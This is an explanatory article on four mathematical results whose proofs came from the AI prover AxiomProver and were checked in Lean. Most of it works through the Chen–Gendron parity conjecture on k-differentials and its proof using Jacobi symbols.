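# The four problems AxiomProver solved in February 2026 and their proofs

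## The four problems, AxiomProver and the Lean proof checker

The company Axiom Math develops AxiomProver, an AI system that proves mathematical theorems. A user gives it a problem in ordinary mathematical language, and it returns a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In early February 2026, Axiom Math posted four papers on the public archive arXiv whose central proofs came from AxiomProver. All four results concern whole numbers, though one of the problems began as a question about the geometry of surfaces.

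Two of the papers prove published conjectures. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Parity of k-Differentials in Genus Zero and One*, proved a simple rule for whether a certain count of pairs of whole numbers is even or odd. Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron had reduced a problem in algebraic geometry to this rule, which they left as a conjecture. Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), in *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups*, proved a formula that Leonid Fel had conjectured. A numerical semigroup is the set of amounts that one can pay exactly with an unlimited supply of coins of given values, provided the values have no common factor.

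Chen, Cummins and colleagues describe the theorem on primes, in *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular* (2026), as new to the best of their knowledge. It concerns a property that became important through Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century work on Fermat's Last Theorem. The remaining paper is *Dead Ends in Square-Free Digit Walks* (2026), also by Chen, Cummins and colleagues. A number is square-free if no square larger than 1 divides it, and a dead end is a square-free number that stops being square-free no matter which digit you append. The paper gives the exact frequency of dead ends, which, it turned out, Leon Mirsky had already found in 1947.

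| Problem | Field | Who posed it, and when | Paper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron conjecture | Algebraic geometry, reduced to number theory | Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron, January 2021 | *Parity of k-Differentials* | For every odd k from 3 upward, a simple formula in k gives the parity of a count of pairs |
| Fel's conjecture | Numerical semigroups | Leonid Fel, December 2020 | *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies* | One explicit formula covers a family of algebraic quantities for every numerical semigroup |
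| Partial regularity | Number theory around Fermat's Last Theorem | No earlier source in the paper | *Almost All Primes* | Almost every prime p divides none of the numerators in an initial stretch of the Bernoulli numbers, up to an index a little below √p |
| Dead ends | Number theory of square-free integers | Prompted by Miller and colleagues, 2024; answered by Mirsky, 1947 | *Dead Ends* | Dead ends have an exact long-run frequency in every number base, about 1.3 in a billion in base ten |

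Two of the mathematicians involved are named Chen. Dawei Chen, of Boston College, helped pose the first conjecture and co-wrote the paper that settles it. Evan Chen, a mathematician at Axiom Math, is an author of all four papers. The Chen–Gendron and Fel conjectures both come from specialist literature and had been open for about five years, which is not long by the standards of number theory.

### Axiom Math and AxiomProver

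Axiom Math is a start-up in Palo Alto, California, whose founding mathematician is the number theorist Ken Ono. The company announced in March 2026 that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to the Axios article *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

Before the February papers, Axiom Math tried AxiomProver on the Putnam, a yearly competition for undergraduates in North America. The 2025 exam took place on December 6 and had 12 problems. Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that an official proctor passed the problems to the company as each half of the exam began. AxiomProver solved 8 of them by the end of the competition and the other 4 over the following days. The company's reported score of 12 out of 12 is correct but includes the 4 problems solved after the competition ended.

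Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes the system as an "autonomous multi-agent ensemble theorem prover", meaning that several AI agents work on one problem without human guidance. The page reports solution times from 43 to 518 minutes. The slowest solution was for a problem about orderings of the numbers from 1 to n, and it shows that formal proofs can be much longer than informal ones. It runs to 2,054 lines of Lean, although the company's mathematicians found the same idea and could sketch it in a couple of paragraphs.

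Most of AxiomProver's design is not public. Axiom Math wrote in January 2026 that a technical report would follow, and its accounts of the system mainly describe the input and output. The system takes a problem in ordinary language, with the necessary definitions, and produces a Lean version of the problem and a Lean proof. The proof counts only once Lean has accepted it. Axiom Math has posted the Lean files for the four results and anyone can run them, so the secrecy matters little for their correctness, but it matters more to a reader who wants to know how the system found its arguments or how many other problems it tried without success.

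The February papers are early work. By May 2026 five journals had accepted papers that pair a conventional article with an AxiomProver proof, and Axiom Math's *Selected publications* includes more ambitious work since then. In October 2026 the company's mathematicians proved a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis for every Dedekind zeta function, a large family that includes the Riemann zeta function. AxiomProver translated their proof into Lean, whereas in the February papers it also found the central arguments.

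### Lean and Mathlib

A proof in a journal is written for people and leaves out steps that an expert can fill in. Occasionally, a step that looked safe turns out to be false. In Lean, which first appeared in 2013 according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the writer must express the definitions, the theorem and the argument in a language with fixed rules of logic. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows by those rules.

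Lean checks proofs with a small core program, the kernel, which does nothing else. Programs outside the kernel, called tactics, fill in routine steps such as rearranging an equation. The kernel checks whatever a tactic produces, so a faulty tactic cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. None of this involves AI, and people wrote Lean proofs by hand for years before language models could write them.

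People writing Lean proofs rarely start from the axioms, because they can use anything in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, by name. In *Introduction to Mathlib*, Rothgang (2026) counted 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors in August 2026, but cautioned that software had generated many of the entries. If a proof needs a notion that Mathlib lacks, its author must first build that notion, which takes a great deal of work in some branches of mathematics. The limits of the library therefore affect which problems a prover can sensibly attempt. According to *Proof of Concept* (2026), Axiom Math chose Fel's conjecture partly because it expected that a proof could avoid most of the missing theory.

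A Lean theorem has two parts, and the distinction runs through everything that follows. Here is a complete one, adapted from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026):

```
theorem turn_round (x y : Nat) (h : x = y) : y = x := by
  exact h.symm
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two natural numbers x and y (`Nat` is Lean's name for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on), then an assumption h, that x = y, and after the last colon the claim, that y = x. Everything after the sign is the formal proof, which turns the equation in h round. If someone shortened the last line to `exact h`, Lean would reject it, because h is the equation x = y and the claim is y = x. Lean treats this difference as a missing step, although a human reader would ignore it.

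One can also write `sorry` in place of a proof. Lean then accepts the statement provisionally and flags it as unproved, which is useful while writing a long proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Theorems* explains that Lean fixes the statement before it processes the proof, so later changes to the proof cannot accidentally alter the statement. AxiomProver puts the formal statement in problem.lean and the formal proof in solution.lean.

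Once Lean has accepted a proof, nobody needs to read the proof to know that the formal statement holds. But Lean checks only the statement in the file, which may differ from what a mathematician meant by the conjecture, so somebody still has to read the statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns of some crude cases. A user can define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5 without proving it, or give the name TheRiemannHypothesis to some complicated formula that is not the Riemann hypothesis.

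Honest mistakes are more likely in practice. In Lean, 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem for natural numbers, because their subtraction stops at zero. A reader who assumed the minus sign had its usual meaning would misunderstand any statement that used it this way. The Chen–Gendron formalization involves a difference of natural numbers, but the formal statement avoids this problem by subtracting in the integers, where 3 − 5 = −2. Chen and colleagues point this out so that readers can check it.

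AxiomProver wrote the formal statements of the four results as well as the proofs. A person therefore needs to compare each statement with the original problem, because AxiomProver could misstate a problem and then correctly prove the misstated version. The definitions need as much scrutiny as the theorem, since a wrong definition changes the meaning of every line that uses it. For the Chen–Gendron result, the theorem and its two definitions fill roughly a dozen lines, and a mathematician who knows a little Lean can compare them with the original in an afternoon.

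The kernel is software and can have bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records that in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that would have let a deliberately deceptive program get any statement accepted, even a false one. The four papers also include each argument in ordinary mathematical prose, written by their human authors, so readers can check it without Lean. No proof checker can determine whether a theorem is new; Lean accepted the proof about dead ends, for example, 79 years after Mirsky's paper.

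### Notation

Several of the proofs use the same handful of symbols.

**Congruence.** The notation a ≡ b (mod k) means that k divides a − b, or equivalently that a and b leave the same remainder on division by k. For example, 17 ≡ 2 (mod 5) because 5 divides 17 − 2 = 15. The integers with a given remainder form a residue class modulo k, so there are k classes. The two classes modulo 2 are the even and the odd numbers, so two counts have the same parity when they are congruent modulo 2. Congruences with the same modulus can be added and multiplied like equations, but dividing both sides by a common factor doesn't always give a valid congruence.

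**Greatest common divisor.** The greatest common divisor of a and k, written gcd(a, k), is the largest whole number that divides both. For example, gcd(12, 18) = 6. If gcd(a, k) = 1, the two numbers are coprime, and it is possible to divide by a modulo k. For example, 3 is coprime to 10, and 3 × 7 = 21 ≡ 1 (mod 10), so multiplying by 7 undoes multiplying by 3 modulo 10. The multiples of 3 from 3 to 27 therefore end in nine different digits. Multiplying by 4 cannot be undone modulo 10, because gcd(4, 10) = 2 and every multiple of 4 ends in an even digit, so none ends in 1.

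**Floor.** The floor ⌊x⌋ is the largest integer not exceeding x, so ⌊3.4⌋ = 3 and ⌊−3.4⌋ = −4. Dividing 17 by 5 gives the quotient ⌊17/5⌋ = 3 and the remainder 2. In general, dividing a by k gives a = k⌊a/k⌋ + r, where the remainder r is between 0 and k − 1. Lean's division of natural numbers rounds down, so a Lean file can express a formula with floors without using a floor symbol.

A set of positive integers has **density** d if the share of the integers from 1 to X that belong to the set approaches d as X grows. The even numbers have density 1/2. The squares have density 0. There are 100 squares up to 10,000, which is 1%, and 1,000 up to a million, which is 0.1%. The non-squares therefore have density 1, and mathematicians express this by saying that almost all positive integers are non-squares. There can still be infinitely many exceptions, as there are here, since there are infinitely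 many squares.

For a set of primes, the comparison is with the number of primes up to X, which is about X/log X (log is the natural logarithm throughout). For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate gives about 72,400. A bound on exceptional primes has to be stricter than a bound on exceptional integers, because the primes as a whole are already a vanishing share of the integers up to X as X grows. The number of exceptional primes up to X has to be small compared with X/log X, not just compared with X.

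**Error terms.** The notation O(·), read "big O", stands for an error whose exact size does not matter. Writing f(X) = g(X) + O(h(X)) means that f(X) and g(X) differ by at most a fixed constant times h(X), for all X in the range being considered. For example, the number of multiples of 7 up to X is X/7 + O(1), because it differs from X/7 by less than 1 however large X is. Up to 1,000 there are 142 multiples, and 1,000/7 is about 142.9.

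A formula of the type cX + O(h(X)) combines a density with an error term. If h(X) grows more slowly than X, the share of integers up to X that are being counted tends to c, which is the density. The convergence may be very slow. With h(X) = X/√(log X), h(X) is smaller than X by a factor of only about 4.6 when X is a billion, and about 15 when X is 10^100. Such a formula gives the exact limit, but without a value for the hidden constant it gives no guarantee about the count up to any particular X.

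## The Chen–Gendron conjecture and the geometry it came from

The Chen–Gendron conjecture involves only whole numbers, but Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron arrived at it while studying surfaces built by gluing flat polygons along their edges. The surface of a cube is an example. It is flat across its edges as well as on its faces, because two neighbouring faces unfold into a plane without stretching. It is not flat at its eight corners, where three right angles meet and the total angle is 270° instead of 360°. Such a point is called a cone point, and the total angle around it is its cone angle.

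Cone angles can also exceed 360°. Gluing each side of a regular octagon to the opposite side brings all eight corners together at a single point. Their angles of 135° add up to 1,080°, or three full turns.

### Flat surfaces and k-differentials

A k-differential describes a surface of this kind using complex analysis. It is defined on a Riemann surface, whose local coordinates are complex numbers. In a coordinate z it has the form f(z)(dz)^k, where k is a positive whole number and f may have zeros and poles (points where it becomes infinite). Near any other point, one can choose z so that the k-differential is (dz)^k, and z then gives a flat map of the neighbourhood. Two such maps of the same region differ by a shift and a rotation through a multiple of 360°/k, since these are the rotations that leave (dz)^k unchanged. So k limits the rotations allowed in the gluing. The octagon needs only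 shifts, so k = 1, while the cube needs quarter turns, so k = 4.

The zeros and poles of f give the cone points. If f behaves like z^m near a point, the point has order m, with m negative at a pole, and its cone angle is 360° × (k + m)/k. Each corner of the cube has a cone angle of 270°, three quarters of a turn, so its order is −1. The octagon's cone point has order 2. When m is −k or less, the formula gives no positive angle, the point lies infinitely far away, and the surface has infinite area.

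The orders always add up to k(2g − 2), where g is the genus, or number of handles. A sphere has genus 0 and a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, has genus 1. The orders at the cube's eight corners add up to −8, which matches the formula for a sphere with k = 4. For the octagon, the sum is 2 = 2g − 2, so the glued surface has genus 2.

### Strata and their connected pieces

All k-differentials with the same k, genus and list of orders form a space called a stratum. Changing the lengths and directions of the polygons' edges while keeping the cone angles fixed moves a surface within its stratum. A stratum can consist of several disconnected pieces, called components. Two surfaces in different components have the same genus and cone angles, but neither can be continuously deformed into the other within the stratum.

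Chen and Yu (2026), in *An algebro-geometric perspective on the topology of moduli spaces of differentials*, describe finding a space's components as the most fundamental step in understanding its topology. Geometers also compute volumes of strata, and a list of components lets them break each volume down by component.

Proving that a stratum is disconnected requires a property that no deformation can alter. Two such properties account for most known cases. The first is a particular kind of half-turn symmetry that respects the cone points, which every surface in a hyperelliptic component has. The second is spin parity, a label that is either even or odd.

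Maxim Kontsevich and Anton Zorich found all the components for k = 1 without poles in 2003. Each stratum has at most three, and it has exactly three if the surface has a single cone point and genus at least 4: a hyperelliptic component and two others, distinguished by odd and even spin parity. Corentin Boissy extended the classification to k = 1 with poles. For k = 2, Erwan Lanneau classified the components for surfaces of finite area, and Chen and Gendron completed the infinite-area case in *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials* (2021). Even for k = 2, a few strata in genus 3 and 4 have an additional component that can't be distinguished by hyperelliptic symmetry or spin parity.

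Very little was known for k ≥ 3 when Chen and Yu wrote their survey in January 2026. Much of the earlier work relied on stretching the polygons. If edges match by shifts and half turns alone, they still match after any linear stretch is applied to all the polygons. This fails when edges match by a third of a turn, because stretching a polygon sideways lengthens a horizontal edge more than the slanted edge it should meet.

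### Spin parity

Suppose first that k = 1 and that every order is even. Consider the complex-valued functions on the surface whose only poles are at the zeros of the differential, each of order at most half that of the zero. At any pole of the differential, the functions must vanish to at least half the order of the pole. These functions form a finite-dimensional vector space, and the spin parity is the parity of its dimension. The dimension can jump as the surface deforms, but Michael Atiyah and David Mumford proved in 1971 that its parity stays the same.

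One can also compute the parity from the flat picture. A surface of genus g has g pairs of loops such that the two loops in a pair cross once and loops from different pairs do not meet. The index of a loop is the net number of full turns that the direction of travel makes along it. Each pair contributes the product of its two indices after 1 is added to each. The parity of the sum of these g products is called the Arf invariant, and Dennis Johnson proved that it equals the spin parity. Even orders are necessary here because pushing a loop across a zero of order m changes its index by m.

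Gluing opposite sides of a square gives a torus without cone points, and its parity is odd by both definitions. Loops parallel to the sides never turn, so the Arf invariant is (0 + 1)(0 + 1) = 1. No poles are allowed, so the only functions are the constants, which form a space of dimension 1.

For larger k, a walker who returns to the starting point may find that "north" has rotated by a multiple of 360°/k. The canonical cyclic cover removes this rotation. It is made from k copies of the surface, each rotated by a different multiple of 360°/k, with the edges reglued across copies so that they match by shifts alone. The resulting surface covers the original k times and carries a differential with k = 1, whose kth power is the original k-differential lifted to the cover. The cover is in one piece if the k-differential is primitive, meaning that it is not a power of a differential with smaller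 k.

A point of order m on the original surface has gcd(m, k) points above it, each of order (m + k)/gcd(m, k) − 1. If all the orders on the cover are even, Chen and Gendron define the spin parity of the k-differential to be that of its cover.

When k is even, the list of orders determines the parity. Lanneau had proved this for k = 2, showing that the parity is that of (a − b)/4, where a is the number of orders that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 and b is the number that leave remainder 3. The surface of a regular tetrahedron has four corners with cone angle 180°, so k = 2 and every order is −1, which leaves remainder 3. The formula gives (0 − 4)/4 = −1, which is odd, and the double cover is a torus without cone points, which has odd parity. Chen and Gendron extended the result to every even k by first passing to a cover on which the k-differential becomes a power of a quadratic differential.

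The case of odd k is harder. The spin parity is then defined exactly when all the orders on the original surface are even. In genus 2 and above, the orders no longer determine the parity. Chen and Gendron showed that primitive k-differentials of both parities occur in every such stratum except the one with k = 3 and a single zero of order 6 in genus 2.

On the sphere every stratum is connected, so the orders must determine the parity, but this does not give a way to compute it. The parity is hard to compute because the cover can be large. If a sphere has three cone points whose orders are coprime to k, the cover has genus (k − 1)/2, which is 10 for k = 21.

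### Two triangles and a torus

The smallest case is k = 3 with three poles of order 2. Each pole has a cone angle of 360° × (3 − 2)/3 = 120°, and the orders add up to −6 = 3 × (−2), so the surface is a sphere. Laying one equilateral triangle on top of another of the same size and gluing them along all three edges produces this surface. Two angles of 60° meet at each corner, which gives the required 120°.

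The cover consists of three copies of this surface, or six triangles, which fit together around a common corner to make a regular hexagon. Gluing the opposite sides of the hexagon completes the cover. Each of the three corners has three times its old cone angle, or 360°, so no cone points remain. The formula for orders on the cover also gives 0, since gcd(−2, 3) = 1 and (−2 + 3)/1 − 1 = 0.

A flat surface without cone points is a torus, and its spin parity is odd, as it was for the square. The parity of the original 3-differential is therefore odd.

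### From functions to pairs of whole numbers

For larger k, we need to count functions on the cover without drawing it. Chen and Gendron reduced this to arithmetic in an appendix to their paper. They began with a sphere that has three cone points, of orders 2m₁, 2m₂ and 2m₃. The orders add up to −2k, so m₁ + m₂ + m₃ = −k. If k divides one of the m's and the differential is primitive, the cover is also a sphere and the parity is even. The important case is when all three m's are coprime to k. The cover then has a single point above each cone point, and we call these points x₁, x₂ and x₃.

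The cover has a symmetry of order k that moves each copy of the surface to the next. The space of functions therefore has a basis of functions that the symmetry only multiplies by a constant. We can record the zeros and poles of any one of these basis functions and add, at each of the three special points, the number of poles that the definition of spin parity allows there. The result is a list of points with nonnegative multiplicities that add up to (k − 3)/2.

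The list must also be symmetric. An ordinary point could appear only together with its k − 1 other images under the symmetry, and the list is too short to contain k points. So the list contains only x₁, x₂ and x₃, with multiplicities c₁, c₂ and c₃.

To decide which triples (c₁, c₂, c₃) come from actual functions, Chen and Gendron worked out every relation between the three points. They found that a triple comes from a function exactly when it satisfies a single congruence modulo k. Different triples give independent functions, so the dimension is the number of triples that satisfy the congruence. They then replaced c₁ and c₂ by b₁ = (k − 1)/2 − c₁ and b₂ = (k − 1)/2 − c₂. The congruence becomes b₂ ≡ nb₁ (mod k), where n is defined modulo k by m₂ ≡ nm₁ (mod k). The condition c₃ ≥ 0 becomes b₁ + b₂ ≥ (k + 1)/2.

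For the two equilateral triangles, the multiplicities add up to 0, so the only triple is (0, 0, 0) and the only pair is (1, 1), which corresponds to the constant functions on the torus.

A triangle with angles of 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7 of 180° gives a slightly larger example. Two copies glued along their edges form a sphere with k = 7 and orders −4, −4 and −6. Here m₁ = m₂ = −2, so n = 1. The possible pairs are (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the space of functions has dimension 2 and the parity is even. The cover has genus 3 and consists of fourteen triangles.

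### The conjecture

For an odd integer k ≥ 3 and any integer n, let N_k(n) be the number of pairs of positive integers (b₁, b₂) such that

- b₁ and b₂ are both at most (k − 1)/2,
- b₁ + b₂ is at least (k + 1)/2, and
- b₂ ≡ nb₁ (mod k).

The Chen–Gendron conjecture is that if gcd(n, k) = gcd(n + 1, k) = 1, then

N_k(n) ≡ ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ (mod 2).

The two conditions on n require all three m's to be coprime to k, since m₂ ≡ nm₁ and m₃ ≡ −(n + 1)m₁. The conjecture would be false without them. For example, when k = 9 and n = 2, n + 1 = 3 shares a factor with 9. Here b₁ and b₂ can be at most 4 and must add up to at least 5. Doubling 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, of which 6 and 8 are too large. Of the two remaining pairs, (1, 2) has too small a sum and (2, 4) qualifies. So N₉(2) = 1, which is odd, while ⌊10/4⌋ = 2 is even.

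The conjecture is surprising because its right-hand side does not involve n, even though the count usually depends on n. For k = 7, no pair qualifies when n = 2, while (1, 3) and (3, 2) qualify when n = 3. The count changes from 0 to 2, but its parity stays the same.

Chen and Gendron checked the conjecture for k up to 21. They also verified it directly for n = 1, where N_k(1) is the number of integers from (k + 1)/4 to (k − 1)/2. They shortened the rest of the work by noting that n and its inverse modulo k give the same count, because one can swap b₁ and b₂. The values they found, together with those for n = 1, are as follows.

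| k | Values of N_k(n) for the permitted n | ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0, 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 11 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 15 | 4 | 4 |
| 17 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| 19 | 1, 3, 5 | 5 |
| 21 | 1, 5 | 5 |

These small numbers cover 71 combinations of k and n, which one could check by hand in a day. They made the pattern believable but gave no reason for it. Chen and Gendron's abstract calls the statement "an amusing conjecture in number theory". In the acknowledgements, Dawei Chen thanks the mathematician Dubi Kelmer for conversations about it.

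The paper does not prove the conjecture, which was still open when Dawei Chen mentioned it to Ken Ono of Axiom Math at the 2026 Joint Mathematics Meetings, according to Chen and colleagues. AxiomProver then found a proof using Jacobi symbols, a standard tool in number theory that does not appear in the geometric argument.

### The parity formulas in genus zero and one

Chen and Gendron had already derived consequences of the conjecture. The two main ones use a number n_k(μ), whose definition requires some background.

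Let Q be the set of prime divisors of k that leave remainder 3 or 5 modulo 8, as 3, 5, 11 and 13 do. Equivalently, Q consists of the odd prime divisors q of k for which ⌊(q + 1)/4⌋ is odd. For an integer m, let ν_Q(m) be the number of prime factors of gcd(m, k) that belong to Q, counted with repetition. For a list of integers μ = (m₁, …, m_r), let n_k(μ) be the number of entries mᵢ for which ν_Q(mᵢ) and ν_Q(k) have different parities.

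Write 2μ for the list with every entry doubled. The two theorems, for odd k, are these:

- **Genus zero.** The k-differentials on a sphere with orders 2μ have the parity of n_k(μ).
- **Genus one.** The k-differentials on a torus with orders 2μ and rotation number d have the parity of n_k(μ) + d + 1.

For the two equilateral triangles, k = 3 and μ = (−1, −1, −1). The prime 3 belongs to Q, so ν_Q(3) = 1, while ν_Q(−1) = 0. All three entries count toward n₃(μ), so n₃(μ) = 3, which is odd, in agreement with the torus.

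The count changes when entries of μ share factors with k. On a sphere with k = 15 and orders −6, −10 and −14, μ = (−3, −5, −7), and both 3 and 5 belong to Q. Then ν_Q(15) = 2, and the values of ν_Q for the three entries are 1, 1 and 0. Only the first two differ in parity from ν_Q(15), so n₁₅(μ) = 2 and the parity is even.

The rotation number d in the second theorem, like the Arf invariant, is calculated from how far a walker turns while going round a loop. It uses two loops on the torus that cross once, with the turning along each measured in units of one kth of a full turn. The rotation number is the greatest common divisor of these two measurements and all the orders. Boissy had shown for k = 1 that different components of a genus-one stratum have different rotation numbers, and the same holds for every k.

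For example, when k = 3 and the orders are 4 and −4, there are two components, with d = 1 and d = 2. Here μ = (2, −2) and n₃(μ) = 2, so by the theorem the first component has the parity of 4 (even) and the second has the parity of 5 (odd).

The proofs use the conjecture only for spheres with three cone points whose orders are coprime to k. If a prime factor of k divides one of the m's, Chen and Gendron pass to a partial cover, which replaces k by a smaller number. If there are more than three cone points, they move two of them onto a separate sphere that touches the rest of the surface at one point. They had proved that the parities of the two parts add up to the parity of the whole, so they can reduce any list of orders on the sphere to lists of three. For the torus they also need the case of two cone points, where they prove without the conjecture that the parity is that of d + 1.

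Both theorems had therefore been proved except for the counting statement, and the 2026 proof makes them unconditional. Since the formula for even k already existed, the spin parity is now known for every k in genus zero and one.

### Higher genus

The conjecture's proof does not determine how many components a stratum has. In genus zero and one, the components were already known, and the new theorems assign a parity to each. For k ≥ 3 and genus at least 2, even the number of components was unknown, and Chen and Yu formally posed the question of finding it in their January survey. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chen and colleagues still describe the classification for k ≥ 3 as largely unknown.

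By then, Apisa and Aygun had classified the components for every k in *Components of strata of k-differentials and their orbit closures* (April 2026). Chen and Gendron had already found the hyperelliptic components, and the non-primitive ones come from smaller k, so only the primitive, non-hyperelliptic components need to be counted. For k > 3 and genus at least 2, each stratum has exactly one such component, unless k is odd and all the orders are even, in which case it has two, distinguished by an Arf invariant. The rule has exceptions for k ≤ 3. One previously unknown exception is that three strata with k = 3 in genus 3 have three such components instead of two.

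Apisa and Aygun did not need the Chen–Gendron conjecture, partly because they compute their Arf invariant on the surface itself rather than on the large cyclic cover. They measure turning in units of one kth of a full turn and apply the usual formula, which works when k is odd. The two invariants can be compared on a torus. If d is even, both loops turn through an even number of units and Apisa and Aygun's invariant is 1. If d is odd, at least one loop turns through an odd number and their invariant is 0. It therefore has the same parity as d + 1, which is the part of the genus-one formula that can vary between components of the same stratum. The other part, n_k(μ), depends only on the orders. It is the correction for passing from the surface to its cover, and computing it required the conjecture.

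## How the Chen–Gendron conjecture was proved

Chen and Gendron had reduced their question about surfaces to the claim that the whole number N_k(n) has the same parity as ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ for every n. Chen and colleagues prove this in a few pages. They write N_k(n) as the difference between two sums and work out the parity of each sum from facts about squares modulo k known since the nineteenth century.

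Throughout, k is an odd number, at least 3, and m = (k − 1)/2. The nonzero remainders modulo k split into a lower half, from 1 to m, and an upper half, from m + 1 to k − 1.

Each pair (b₁, b₂) that N_k(n) counts must satisfy b₂ ≡ nb₁ (mod k), and b₂ is smaller than k, so b₂ is the remainder of nb₁. So N_k(n) is the number of b from 1 to m for which the remainder r of nb lies in the lower half and b + r is at least m + 1.

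### The Jacobi symbol

The squares of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 leave remainders 1, 4, 9, 5 and 3 when divided by 11, and the squares of 6 to 10 leave the same remainders in reverse order. So 3 is a square modulo 11 and 2 is not. For an odd prime p and an integer a that p does not divide, the symbol (a/p), which is not a fraction, is +1 if a is a square modulo p and −1 if it is not. So (3/11) = +1 and (2/11) = −1.

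In 1837 Carl Jacobi extended the symbol to every odd k by multiplying the symbols for the prime factors of k, each taken as often as it occurs. For example, (2/15) = (2/3)(2/5) = (−1)(−1) = +1. When k is composite, however, a value of +1 no longer guarantees a square. In this example, 2 is not a square modulo 15 because it is not a square modulo 3.

The Jacobi symbol (a/k) depends only on the remainder of a modulo k, and (a/kl) = (a/k)(a/l) for odd k and l. If a and k have a common factor greater than 1, the symbol is 0.

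### Three classical facts

The **Gauss–Schering lemma** gives the symbol (a/k) by counting remainders. Let a be coprime to k, and let g be the number of multiples a, 2a, …, ma whose remainders modulo k lie in the upper half. Then (a/k) = (−1)^g. For k = 11 and a = 3, the remainders are 3, 6, 9, 1 and 4. Two of them, 6 and 9, are in the upper half, so (3/11) = +1, as before.

Gauss published the lemma for prime k in 1808. The proof folds the remainders into the lower half by replacing every remainder r in the upper half with k − r. The remainders 3, 6, 9, 1, 4 become 3, 5, 2, 1, 4. The folded remainders are always the numbers 1 to m in some order. If two multiples ai and aj gave the same folded remainder, k would divide a(i − j) or a(i + j), which is impossible for two different numbers i and j between 1 and m.

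Each fold changes a sign, because k − r ≡ −r (mod k). Multiplying the m remainders therefore gives a^m × m! ≡ (−1)^g × m! (mod k). If k is prime, m! cancels, leaving a^m ≡ (−1)^g. Euler had already shown that a^m ≡ (a/k) for prime k, so the lemma follows.

For composite k, Euler's rule can fail, so the lemma needs a different proof. Chen and colleagues cite one that Morgan Jenkins published in 1867. Chan and Chua, in *The quadratic reciprocity law and the Gauss–Schering lemma*, derive the lemma from the law of quadratic reciprocity. The composite version seems to be less familiar than the prime one. McAdam proved in *Quadratic reciprocity and the Jacobi symbol* that the Jacobi symbol always satisfies Gauss's lemma, and called this a fact "which we have never seen mentioned".

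**Eisenstein's lemma** uses the quotients instead of the remainders. Let S = ⌊a/k⌋ + ⌊2a/k⌋ + … + ⌊ma/k⌋. If a is positive, odd and coprime to k, then (a/k) = (−1)^S. For k = 11 and a = 3, the quotients are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so S = 2 and the symbol is again +1. The lemma does not extend to even a. For a = 4, the quotients are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so S = 3 and the formula would give −1, but (4/11) = +1 because 4 is a square.

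The last fact is the **rule for (2/k)**. The symbol is +1 if k leaves remainder 1 or 7 when divided by 8, and −1 if it leaves remainder 3 or 5. For example, (2/7) = +1 and (2/11) = −1.

### The conjecture in terms of (2/k)

Applying the Gauss–Schering lemma to a = 2 gives a formula for (2/k) that matches the conjecture. The multiples of 2 are 2, 4, …, k − 1, which are all smaller than k and so are their own remainders. There are m of them, and ⌊m/2⌋ lie in the lower half, so m − ⌊m/2⌋ = ⌊(m + 1)/2⌋ lie in the upper half. Since m + 1 = (k + 1)/2, this number equals ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋.

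For k = 11, for example, the even numbers in the upper half are 6, 8 and 10, and ⌊12/4⌋ = 3. It follows that ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ is even exactly when (2/k) = +1, and the Chen–Gendron conjecture becomes

(−1)^N_k(n) = (2/k).

Chen and colleagues obtain the same equation from the fact that the parity of ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ and the Jacobi symbol (2/k) both repeat whenever k increases by 8. They call this link to Jacobi symbols "the key observation that had not been noticed earlier".

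Rewriting the right-hand side suggests which tools to try, because both N_k(n) and the Gauss–Schering lemma involve multiples whose remainders fall in a particular half. When n = 1, the remainder of b is b itself, so the condition b + r ≥ m + 1 means that 2b is in the upper half, and N_k(1) is the Gauss–Schering count for a = 2. For other values of n, the connection is less direct.

### Step 1: a difference of two sums

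The connection for general n goes through the floor sum

F_k(a) = ⌊(a + m)/k⌋ + ⌊(2a + m)/k⌋ + … + ⌊(ma + m)/k⌋.

Adding m to ai before dividing by k and rounding down gives the integer nearest to ai/k. If ai = kq + r, then ⌊(ai + m)/k⌋ is q when r ≤ m and q + 1 when r ≥ m + 1. Ties cannot occur because k is odd. So F_k(a) is the sum of a/k, 2a/k, …, ma/k, each rounded to the nearest integer.

The identity at the centre of the proof is

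N_k(n) = F_k(n + 1) − F_k(n).

It holds term by term. For each b from 1 to m, dividing nb by k gives nb = kq + r, with remainder r. The terms for b in F_k(n) and F_k(n + 1) are nb/k and (n + 1)b/k, each rounded. Subtracting the whole number q from both fractions doesn't change the difference between their rounded values, so it is enough to round r/k and (r + b)/k.

Suppose r ≤ m. Then r/k rounds to 0. The other fraction, (r + b)/k, is less than 1 because r + b is at most 2m, so it rounds to 0 or 1. It rounds to 1 exactly when r + b ≥ m + 1.

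Now suppose r ≥ m + 1, so r/k rounds to 1. Since r is at most 2m and b is at most m, the fraction (r + b)/k is at most 3m/(2m + 1), which is less than 3/2. Therefore (r + b)/k also rounds to 1, and the difference is 0.

The two terms for b therefore differ by 1 if r ≤ m and r + b ≥ m + 1, which are exactly the conditions for N_k(n) to count the pair (b, r). Otherwise the terms are equal. Adding up the differences for b = 1, …, m gives the identity.

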